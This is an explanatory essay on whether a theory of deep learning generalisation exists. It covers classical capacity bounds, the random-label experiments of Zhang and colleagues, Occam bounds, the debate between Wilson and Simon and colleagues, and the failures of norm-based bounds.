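# Does a theory of why deep learning generalises already exist?

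## Why the success of very large networks needed explaining

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers, on examples of a task. After training on fifty thousand labelled photographs, a good network can usually name the object in a photograph outside that set. Researchers call this ability generalisation. Everyone who uses these systems relies on it, but the standard mathematics of learning, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1971, gives no reason to expect it from large networks.

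### Networks, errors and gaps

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Once every weight has a value, the network computes one function, which might map the pixels of an image to one of ten labels.

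Training is the search for good weights. The programmer starts from random values and picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. Gradient descent then repeatedly finds the small change to the weights that would lower the average loss on the training examples fastest, and moves the weights a little in that direction. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples each time. The goal is a low loss on new examples, but Favero (2025) explains in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that nobody can minimise that directly, because nobody knows the distribution that the examples come from.

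For a classifier, the training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, assuming fresh examples come independently from the same source as the training examples. Researchers estimate the true error by the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. When the gap is small, the training error is a reliable guide to the true error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, borrow the phrase "what you see is what you get" for this situation. A classifier with a small gap can still be poor, since one that gets half of the training examples and half of fresh examples wrong has a gap of zero.

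A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. It interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any with a wrong label. Interpolation barely constrains the network's outputs on new inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so there are $10^{10{,}000}$ ways to label the test images, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them while still fitting the training data exactly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues framed the whole puzzle as the question of why training finds one of the very few functions that also do well on the test images. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally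 well.

### What classical theory leads one to expect

The classical worry about large networks is that they might fit their training data by luck. A function that guesses at random on twenty yes-or-no questions has about one chance in a million of getting all twenty right. Among a million such functions, roughly one will do so, and a learner that selects functions by their training record will select that one. In *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture, Isola (2024) calls this lucky function a false positive. False positives are more likely with more candidate functions and less likely with more data.

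The exact statement takes only two steps. Fix one function, before seeing the data, and let $n$ be the number of training examples. The probability that its training error falls short of its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. Now let the learner choose from a finite class $H$ containing $|H|$ functions. The probability that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|H|$ times as large. Set that product equal to a small failure probability $\delta$, solve for $\varepsilon$, and it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class satisfies

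$$\text{generalisation gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the guarantee holds for every function at once, it covers whichever function the training procedure returns. Theorists call this uniform convergence.

With a million candidate functions, 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points, which is excellent. But one of the image classifiers discussed below has 1,649,402 weights. If each is stored as a 32-bit number, $\ln|H|$ can be as large as 36.6 million, and the same formula bounds the gap at 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is vacuous. Reducing it to five points would take about 7.3 billion images. Even at one bit per weight, the bound is 3.4. These counts are too high because many settings of the weights compute the same function, but the bound falls below 1 only if $\ln|H|$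 is below 100,000, or less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

Theorists usually treat weights as real numbers, which makes the class infinite, so they need another way of counting. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension uses the fact that even an infinite class can label $n$ given points in only finitely many ways. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. Straight lines in a plane can separate some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. If a class has VC dimension $d$, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves $\sin \alpha x$, which have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, however, it grows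 with the number of weights.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise on the particular inputs at hand. Flip a fair coin for each training input $x_i$, write the result as $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the flips, and average over all sequences of flips:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

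For functions with outputs $\pm 1$, a value near 0 means the class can barely fit noise, and the gap is small. A value of 1 means every sequence of flips is matched by some function in the class, and the bound is vacuous. The measure depends on the actual inputs, so it can be much smaller than the VC dimension would suggest, but it does not depend on the true labels.

The advice to practitioners was to keep the class of functions small, or else to add explicit regularisation, which is a penalty or restriction that trades some fit to the training data for simplicity. Too large a class overfits by picking up chance patterns in the sample, but the class also can't be too small, or it will miss real patterns and underfit.

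Neural networks were hard to reconcile with this advice well before they were large by present standards. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, the statistician Leo Breiman (1995) listed questions about them that he considered important and largely unanswered. The first was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" and the next was what their effective number of parameters is.

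That second question suggests an explanation that was still reasonable twenty years later. The class of functions that a network could compute with some setting of its weights may be enormous, while the class that training can reach (the network's effective capacity) is modest. Or perhaps the regularisers that practitioners habitually use restrict the class. Either way, the classical account would still hold, with a smaller $H$ in the formula.

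### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in standard image collections with a random one, then trained standard networks on the result with the same settings as before. A picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane" throughout training. Nothing in such data helps to classify new images, so a network with modest effective capacity should have failed to fit the data.

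The networks fitted them with little trouble. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tried smaller versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also tried two plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. All had between 24 and 35 weights per training image, and each reached at least 99.8% training accuracy with the true labels. The figures below are percentages, and random guessing gives 10.

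| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularised | Test accuracy, true labels, not regularised | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (reduced) | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (reduced) | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
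| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Without regularisation, Inception reached perfect training accuracy on both the true and the random labels, but the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones. Memorising the random labels increased total training time only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but the network then converged quickly.

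ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. When trained on it with random labels, the full-size Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the settings for the random labels, and suspected that some tuning would have brought training accuracy to 100%.

They also varied the amount of label corruption by giving each CIFAR-10 image a random class with probability $p$. At every value of $p$, the networks fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily with $p$, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate values, the networks therefore memorised the corrupted labels and still learned the pattern in the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fitting noise ruins a model.

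Other variants changed the images. One applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image, another gave each image its own rearrangement, and a third replaced the pixels with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the real data. The networks again reached zero training error. They even started to converge sooner on the noise images than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this may be because noise images lie further apart from one another than natural images of the same class do, which makes it easier to give each its own label.

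Regularisation was the second possible explanation. The experiments covered data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). Turning all of these off reduced the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points, while replacing that network with a fully connected one lowered it by about ten times as much. Regularisation made a larger difference on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without it, and data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. That 18-point drop is substantial, but 59.80% accuracy on a thousand-class problem, from a network with no explicit regulariser and over 99% training accuracy, still needs explaining.

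Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

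A short theorem accompanies the experiments. For any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any target values, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can match all the values exactly. The network has $n$ hidden units and computes

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\, 0).$$

The construction begins with a direction $a$ along which the $n$ points project to $n$ different positions. It numbers the points in that order and places the thresholds $b_j$ so that exactly one falls just before each point. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two units, and so on. The construction sets $w_1$ to give the first point its value, then $w_2$ to correct the second, and each later weight to correct the next point without changing the value at any earlier one. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28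 pixels in three colours as in the experiments, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the tested networks. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, while the experiments showed that ordinary training finds weights that memorise.

### What the experiments rule out, and what they leave open

A little over four years later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) turned their experiment into a general test in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. The test is to compute any quantity that supposedly explains generalisation twice, once for training on the true labels and once for training on random ones. If the two values are the same, the quantity cannot be the explanation, because generalisation occurs in the first case and is impossible in the second.

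Only the labels differ between the two runs, so a measure that doesn't depend on the labels can't account for the difference in generalisation. VC dimension depends only on the architecture. Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but these are the same in both runs. Uniform stability, which is the most that a training method's output can change when one training example is replaced, is a property of the method, which is also the same in both runs. Any valid bound built from these measures must allow for the 90-point gap on random labels, so it must also allow for the same gap on the true labels.

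The finite-class formula gives no useful bound for such networks. If training can fit nearly every assignment of ten labels to 50,000 images, it can reach around $10^{50{,}000}$ functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 115,000, which puts the bound above 100% regardless of how many weights the network has. Using effective capacity instead doesn't help, because it is also large enough to memorise the training set.

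Whatever makes the network easy to optimise also cannot explain why it generalises, because SGD drives the training error to zero or near it with either set of labels.

None of this refutes the classical theorems, because their conditions do not hold here. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, those conditions are necessary for a guarantee of success, but not for success itself. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, including a source of random labels. The theorems therefore allow a network with unlimited capacity to memorise to do well on the particular kinds of data that people give it.

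The result also does not rule out measures that depend on the labels. The size of the trained weights can differ between the two runs, and so can the margin by which the network scores its chosen label above the runner-up. A bound that uses such a quantity can in principle pass the test, and later attempts to make class-wide bounds work started from these quantities. Weaker notions of stability that take the data into account are not ruled out either, though Zhang and colleagues noted that theorists had found them difficult to use.

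The experiments show that networks could memorise true labels, but not that they do. Something about real labels, together with the architecture and the training method, leads to a different kind of solution, and the randomisation test does not identify what it is. In the 2016 paper, the group looked for clues in linear models, where similar behaviour appears. By 2021 the group could list tighter bounds, studies of the bias that training introduces and new work on interpolation, but it still described a full mathematical account as a challenge.

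## What the claim that a theory exists means, and who makes it

Researchers now disagree about whether such an account exists. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contradicts Zhang's group, writing that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call present understanding "primitive" and say the theory is still to come. The two papers use "theory" to mean different things, so they conflict less than these statements suggest.

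### Four things a theory might deliver

A theory might provide a guarantee, which is a proven upper limit on a network's error on new data. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who showed that a network with millions of parameters trained on CIFAR-10 has a true error of at most 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. This bound is far from vacuous, but calculating it requires the trained network and its training error, so it can't forecast anything before training. It also relies on the trained network being compressible, without explaining why it is. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from about 2022, raises the more general reservation that a proof settles whether a bound is true, so experiments can't refute it as they can a scientific theory.

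An explanation identifies what produces the behaviour. Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear function in each unit, offer a small example. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its training is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Take the smallest case, with two layers of one weight each, $a$ and $b$, and suppose the network has to learn to multiply its input by $s$. If both weights start at the same small positive value, gradient descent with very small steps changes their product $u = ab$ at the rate

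$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

The product grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. The time this takes is proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that larger deep linear networks can behave like many copies of this equation, one for each independent component of the relation between inputs and outputs. This requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights suitably aligned with the task. Under these conditions, the network learns strong components before weak ones. Simon and colleagues report a hypothesis that this order helps generalisation by separating signal from noise. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first. For a real image classifier, though, the result only suggests a mechanism. It doesn't bound the classifier's error, predict its test accuracy or help an engineer choose settings.

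Theorists can sometimes make quantitative predictions before training without having an explanation. Kernel methods compare new inputs with training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, and formulas can estimate their test error from that measure and the task. As Mingard and colleagues point out, the formulas specify exactly how a method's inductive bias must match the task, but they don't explain where the bias comes from or why it so often matches. Researchers also use scaling laws to forecast a large network's loss from its size, data and computing budget, but there is no agreed explanation for these laws.

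Finally, a theory might offer practical guidance. The learning rate sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step, and under the usual conventions its best value falls as a network gets wider. Engineers would then have to search for it again at each size, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and the learning rate with width so that the best setting stays nearly constant, a method called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. An engineer can use little computation to tune a narrow network and then use the same setting on a wide one, but μP doesn't predict the error that the wide network will reach. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory behind μP also doesn't fully explain how well it works, because the theory describes networks of unlimited width.

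The 2022 blog post shows how much the verdict depends on what one asks of a theory. It says that nobody could predict how well a given network would generalise, or even which of two networks would do better. According to the post, researchers knew of properties that correlate with generalisation but had found none that cause it, since every candidate failed in some experiment. The post also says that they knew of mechanisms by which gradient descent tends to avoid the worst solutions. It answers both "yes" and "no" to whether they understood intuitively why class-wide bounds are uninformative, because they knew that networks tend to learn smooth functions and that most real data are fairly smooth, but could not state this tendency formally.

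### Two questions about generalisation

Mingard and colleagues, who work with Ard Louis at Oxford, separate two questions that people often conflate. The first-order question is why learners that could memorise anything generalise at all. The second-order question is how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a first-order question is why even a plain fully connected network did far better than guessing on CIFAR-10, and a second-order question is why the small Inception network beat that network by 33 points.

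Practitioners spend most of their effort on second-order questions, and changes of architecture, tuning or data augmentation can matter a great deal. Mingard and colleagues set these aside because all such improvements start from a network that already generalises well, contrary to classical expectations. The first-order question also applies to kernel methods, which can also memorise random data but still reach small errors on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10. An answer that relied on a feature found only in neural networks would therefore be too narrow.

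The claim that a basic theory exists is easiest to defend when it is limited to the first-order question. The theory then has to give an explanation backed by a guarantee, but it doesn't have to predict test accuracy or rank architectures.

### The argument that a basic theory exists

The best case for this claim, which draws mainly on Wilson and on Mingard and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, trained networks favour simple ones.
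2. Natural tasks have simple solutions.
3. A learner that favours simple functions on such tasks provably generalises.
4. This answers the first-order question.

The proof behind the third step is a small change to the bound for finite classes given earlier. That calculation divided the allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among all the functions, but one can also divide it unequally. Before seeing the data, give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, such that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. The total is still at most $\delta$, and Hoeffding's inequality now shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

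$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The class can be infinite, as long as one can list its members. The larger a function's weight $P(h)$, the tighter its bound. One can favour simple functions by describing each function with a string of bits, so that no description is the beginning of another, and setting $P(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$, where $\ell(h)$ is the length of the description. The result is an Occam bound, which is looser for functions with longer descriptions.

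With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a function with a 1,000-bit description has a gap of at most 8.4 percentage points. At 10,000 bits the limit is 26 points. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a function that has memorised them typically needs a description about that long, and its bound exceeds 100%. The same network may be able to compute all of these functions, and the formula does not include its number of weights. Wilson stresses that such bounds pass the test Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, because they can differ between true and random labels.

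The theorem limits only the gap, and a classifier with a small gap can still be poor. Good performance requires a simple function that fits the data, so natural tasks must have such functions and training must find them. Mingard and colleagues describe this condition as an inductive bias that aligns with the data, so that the learner can reach zero training error with a function that it gave high probability in advance. No learner has this advantage on every task, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when their performance is averaged over every possible target function.

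### What would refute it, and why critics find it cheap

The claim that networks favour simple functions would be false if training usually ended at complicated functions when simple ones fitted equally well. It could also be true but irrelevant, if weakening the preference didn't harm generalisation. Mingard and colleagues note that earlier studies couldn't test this second possibility well because they couldn't change the preference much. They found a type of network in which the spread of the starting weights controls the strength of the preference. When they weakened it, the networks generalised significantly worse on simple targets, as expected if the preference helps explain generalisation.

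Defining "simple" is a harder problem. The measure that fits the theorem best is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use substitutes. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether networks minimise any precise notion of complexity, such as program length, circuit size or the size of the weights. They write that theorists have so far characterised the bias towards simple functions precisely only in highly specific settings. The argument also needs to use the same measure throughout. If networks tend to learn smooth functions but the theorem is about description length, someone still has to prove that those smooth functions have short descriptions.

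A counterexample to the claim about natural tasks would be a task on which networks generalise well even though every accurate function has a description that is long relative to the amount of training data. It is hard to prove that a task is like this, because failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. Supporters have an easier job, because for any given task they need only one accurate function with a short description, and they can look for it by compressing a trained network.

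No experiment can refute the theorem, but its conditions can fail. The training examples must be independent and come from the same source as the new ones, and the code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Language models do not fit the theorem's conditions neatly, because the words in a text depend on one another and the usual loss has no upper limit, though Wilson cites work that adapts the bounds to both problems. Even where the theorem holds, it would be useless if trained networks could not be compressed enough to bring the bound below 100%.

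The last step, a judgement about what counts as an answer, draws the strongest criticism. Critics object that if networks generalise because training selects simple functions and simple functions suit natural data, both of those facts still need explaining. Simon and colleagues cite Wilson's paper for the idea of a bias towards simple functions and agree that the idea captures something important. But they think theorists still have to specify how the architecture, the training process and the data produce the bias, and expect the answer to depend on particular properties of deep learning and natural data. The blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* makes the related complaint that a purely statistical view of deep learning misses crucial aspects of its success.

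None of the four steps refers to layers or gradient descent. Wilson sees this generality as a merit because it supports his claim that neural networks are not a special case, while his critics think it shows that the argument explains little about deep learning. Both views can be right. If its two empirical claims are true, the argument explains how a model that can memorise anything could generalise, which was the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues posed. But it does not explain why those claims hold for networks in particular.

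### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson's own version of the argument rests on what he calls soft inductive biases, which leave every function available but penalise some of them. The classical advice was to exclude unsuitable functions altogether, as a convolutional network does. It amounts to a fully connected network with many of its weights removed and others forced to be equal. A soft alternative could be to train a fully connected network with a penalty on any weight that a convolutional network wouldn't have. Wilson's simplest demonstration is a high-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers.

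He supports the idea with experiments by Finzi and colleagues from 2021, who turned hard symmetry constraints into soft preferences. On data with an exact symmetry, such as molecules that behave the same in any orientation, the soft version was often as good as a model with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was approximate or absent, the soft version did significantly better. This is good evidence that a large class of functions with suitable preferences can do at least as well as a small class.

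Wilson treats the number of parameters in the same way. He argues that adding parameters enlarges the class of functions but also strengthens the preference for compressible ones, so much that a larger network can take less memory to store after training than a smaller one. He calls the reason for this a "fascinating open question". His account is therefore incomplete on the origin of the preference, which is the point his critics single out.

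Wilson's case is partly historical. In 1995, the year Breiman asked why heavily parameterised networks don't overfit, David MacKay wrote that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are related to the Occam bound but cover distributions over functions, date from the late 1990s. Wilson complains that Zhang and colleagues gave them a single sentence in their 2021 paper. The complaint is fair for 2021 but less so for 2016, the year of the random-label experiments, because the earliest non-vacuous bounds for deep networks that Wilson cites appeared in 2017.

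Wilson also says that he is not claiming deep learning is fully understood. His thesis covers overparameterisation, the harmless fitting of noise, and the way test error can fall again as models grow past the point of interpolation. He considers other features more distinctive of neural networks. The most important is representation learning, in which a network learns its own measure of similarity. Photographs of two different faces turned to the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them as similar. Wilson writes that it is not entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this. Another distinctive feature is mode connectivity. A network trained twice from different starting points ends with different weights, but researchers can find a simple curve between the two sets of weights along which the training loss stays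 close to zero.

### Simon and colleagues' case for an emerging theory

Simon and his thirteen co-authors mean a theory that describes important statistics of a network's training, internal representations, final weights and performance. They call it learning mechanics because gradients push a network through the space of possible weights much as forces push an object through physical space. They are optimistic because researchers can see and measure every weight, gradient and loss value. They think the difficulty is that the known ingredients interact in complicated ways. They use "primitive" to describe current practice, in which engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error and theory plays little part in daily work.

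They offer five lines of evidence that the theory is emerging. Theorists can exactly solve simplified models such as deep linear networks, although they have no general framework for models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. Calculations also become easier in certain limits, such as infinite width or depth.

The next line of evidence is that some large-scale quantities follow simple empirical laws. Scaling laws are the best known, but a law about curvature is easier to derive. Suppose the loss has curvature $\lambda$ along some direction, and the learning rate is $\eta$. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and every step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on the whole training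 set at every step, the largest curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. Theorists can explain quantitatively why it stops there, but not why it climbs in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also point to progress in understanding the settings that engineers choose. Besides μP, they cite a rule for SGD that says doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. They also argue that very different networks share some behaviour. Several kinds of diffusion model, which generate images by removing noise, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to grow more alike as the models improve, although recent work found that this depends crucially on how one measures likeness.

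Most of this evidence is about how training proceeds, and bears only indirectly on why the trained network generalises. The paper's list of open questions includes how curvature affects generalisation and what a theory of natural data would look like.

The group sets out seven requirements for the finished theory:

- It should be fundamental, which means deriving its conclusions from the equations of training.
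- It should be mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative statements.
- It should be predictive, so that simple experiments can check it.
- It should be comprehensive, covering training, representations and final weights in one picture.
- It should be intuitive, because the aim is insight and not technical difficulty.
- It should be useful, for example by reducing the need for tuning, helping to design datasets and providing foundations for work on AI safety.
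- It should be humble, with explicit limits on where it applies.

The group deliberately left guarantees off the list. It prefers accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. Wilson's theorem can be correct and still fall short by this standard, because it doesn't predict what a particular training run will do.

Simon and colleagues also answer five kinds of sceptic. To those who say that decades of effort have failed, they reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that many more people now work on the theory, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points show that past failure is weak evidence against a theory, but they are hardly evidence for one. To those who think large language models are too complicated, they reply that theories of small parts, such as μP, are already useful. To those who say that a model's high-level behaviour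 is what matters, they compare their own project to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three. They agree with those who want a theory of data, but think a theory of learning is necessary as well. To those who suggest that AI will work out the theory first, they reply that theory is already useful and that people will need to understand it to oversee AI systems.

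### Replies from reviewers

In *Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, read the paper more as a manifesto for a research programme than as a neutral assessment. He thought it made a stronger case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. In his view, the field has mostly reproduced results that experimenters already knew. He accepted μP as an exception, but added that such rules can also be derived by experiment or from toy models. He also said that the engineers he had talked to had not found this academic theory useful for large language models. He objected to the paper's title because he thought learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Even if it succeeds, he would not call it a scientific theory of deep learning as a whole.

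A commenter on the review argued that the lack of practical results supports the theory. The commenter reasoned that if sophisticated theories of learning can't connect with the most advanced models, the missing complexity is probably in the data, and that researchers know this only because the theories are good. Chan replied that the random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that a theory must refer to the particular task. He added that generalisation can't depend on data alone, since a rock doesn't generalise however much data it is given. His reply fits the four-step argument, which needs claims about both networks and tasks.

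In a separate exchange with Chan, Dmitry Vaintrob compared the theory behind mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, to physics before the standard model of elementary particles. He imagined people who fear that the sun will destroy the earth and have only the physics known before the Second World War. They cannot explain the sun even approximately with any of their tools. Vaintrob argued that this would not mean they were on the wrong track, because a theory explains only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of its parts are in place.

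Chan replied that physicists of that period knew the sun's composition, the source of its energy, and how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars are related. They had also proposed two possible end states and had a good idea of the time scale. In his view, deep learning theory in 2016 had a counterpart only to the time scale, namely the observation of how well deep learning worked in practice. By 2026 it also had scaling laws as a counterpart to the relations between stellar properties, and wide-network limits as a rough counterpart to the end states. He saw only the most rudimentary beginnings of a counterpart to the composition and energy source, which would be the mechanism by which gradient descent produces capable systems. Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections.

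If a defender of the four-step argument offered simplicity bias as the missing mechanism, Chan would probably not be satisfied, because it describes what training tends to produce but not how. He wants more research on theory, but thinks an approach meant to explain large parts of deep learning should have a clear new insight, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, that sets it apart from learning theory before 2019. Without one, he would remain sceptical until the approach produced interesting empirical results, though he became slightly more positive within days, after reading more of the work on wide networks.

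*thoughts on learning mechanics* is a more sympathetic response, from a researcher whose own work belongs to the programme. Its author thinks deep learning reverses the usual order of physics. Physicists often find special cases before the general law, but in deep learning the basic law, the rule that updates the weights, is known from the start. The author feels confident about what SGD and similar methods do to the weights and to curvature, but doesn't see how this connects to why networks generalise, or why some training methods generalise better than others. The author also hasn't yet found a satisfying theory of data. Because these doubts come from someone within the programme, they are stronger evidence than an outsider's would be that learning mechanics has not yet answered the first-order question.

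In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026), Zhao treats deep learning theory as "a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs", each of which reveals a real mechanism under its own assumptions, rather than looking for a single verdict. For example, a theorem about very wide networks may explain why training converges but not how a network learns its features.

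## Bounds that cover every function a network could learn

After the random-label experiments, many theorists kept uniform convergence but tried to shrink the class of functions, hoping to cover only those that gradient descent reaches on real data. Nobody can list those functions, so theorists described them by measurable properties of the trained network: the size of its weights, how far training moved them, and the margin by which the network scores the correct label above the highest-scoring wrong label.

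### Norms and margins in place of parameter counts

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published an influential bound of this kind in 2017. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro soon proved a similar one by a different route. For a network with $L$ layers of at most $m$ units each, trained on $n$ examples, the latter has the form

$$\text{true error} \le \begin{pmatrix}\text{fraction of training examples}\\ \text{with margin at most } \gamma\end{pmatrix} + C\,\frac{B L\sqrt{m}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\,\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2\,\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_k-W_k^0\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}},$$

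where $C$ is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithms. The threshold $\gamma$ is open to choice. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the last term but makes more training examples count as errors.

The spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer $k$ can stretch a vector. ReLU units never push two vectors further apart, so the product of these norms over all layers limits how much the network can magnify a small change. If the product is small and the margins are large, the network gives the same answers after small changes to its weights. Many neighbouring weight settings then count as one function, which makes the class effectively smaller. Dividing by $\gamma$ also removes the effect of scale, since doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margins and the product without changing any answer.

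The square root at the end measures how far training moved each layer from its starting weights $W_k^0$, relative to that layer's spectral norm. A network that ends near its starting point belongs to a small class that one can specify before seeing any data. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the ordinary length of a matrix treated as one long list of numbers, $B$ is the length of the longest input, and $L\sqrt{m}$ is the remaining explicit dependence on the network's size.

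Networks trained on true labels tend to finish with smaller norms and larger margins than those trained on random labels, so a bound like this can pass the randomisation test. It is still vacuous for realistic networks. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard defence, which is that the constants in the proofs are larger than necessary and that a bound is meant to identify what generalisation depends on. On this view, a bound that is far too large can still be informative, as long as it rises and falls with the true generalisation gap.

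### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how bounds change as the training set grows. Test error falls with more training data, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall too. They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep and 1,024 units wide, on between 128 and 32,768 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They updated the weights after every example and stopped training once the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

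Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds of both groups grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, using 256 times as much data divides the test error by about 11 and multiplies the bounds by more than 40.

Together, the norms grew faster than the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. If the five layers share the growth equally, each spectral norm grows as $n^{0.2}$, and so does the relative distance in the formula. The bound then grows as $n^{1+0.2-0.5} = n^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate. The older bounds based on parameter counts are also far too large, but they shrink as the training set grows.

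Nagarajan and Kolter looked for ways to fix the newer bounds. Two networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples also ended further apart when the samples were larger, which suggests that measuring distance from a different reference point would not help. Raising $\gamma$ did not remove the growth either. In a blog post, their research group, Locus Lab, repeated the test on a small artificial task with $\gamma$ set to the median margin. Half of the training examples then count as errors, which already makes the guarantee useless, and the remaining term still mostly rose with more data.

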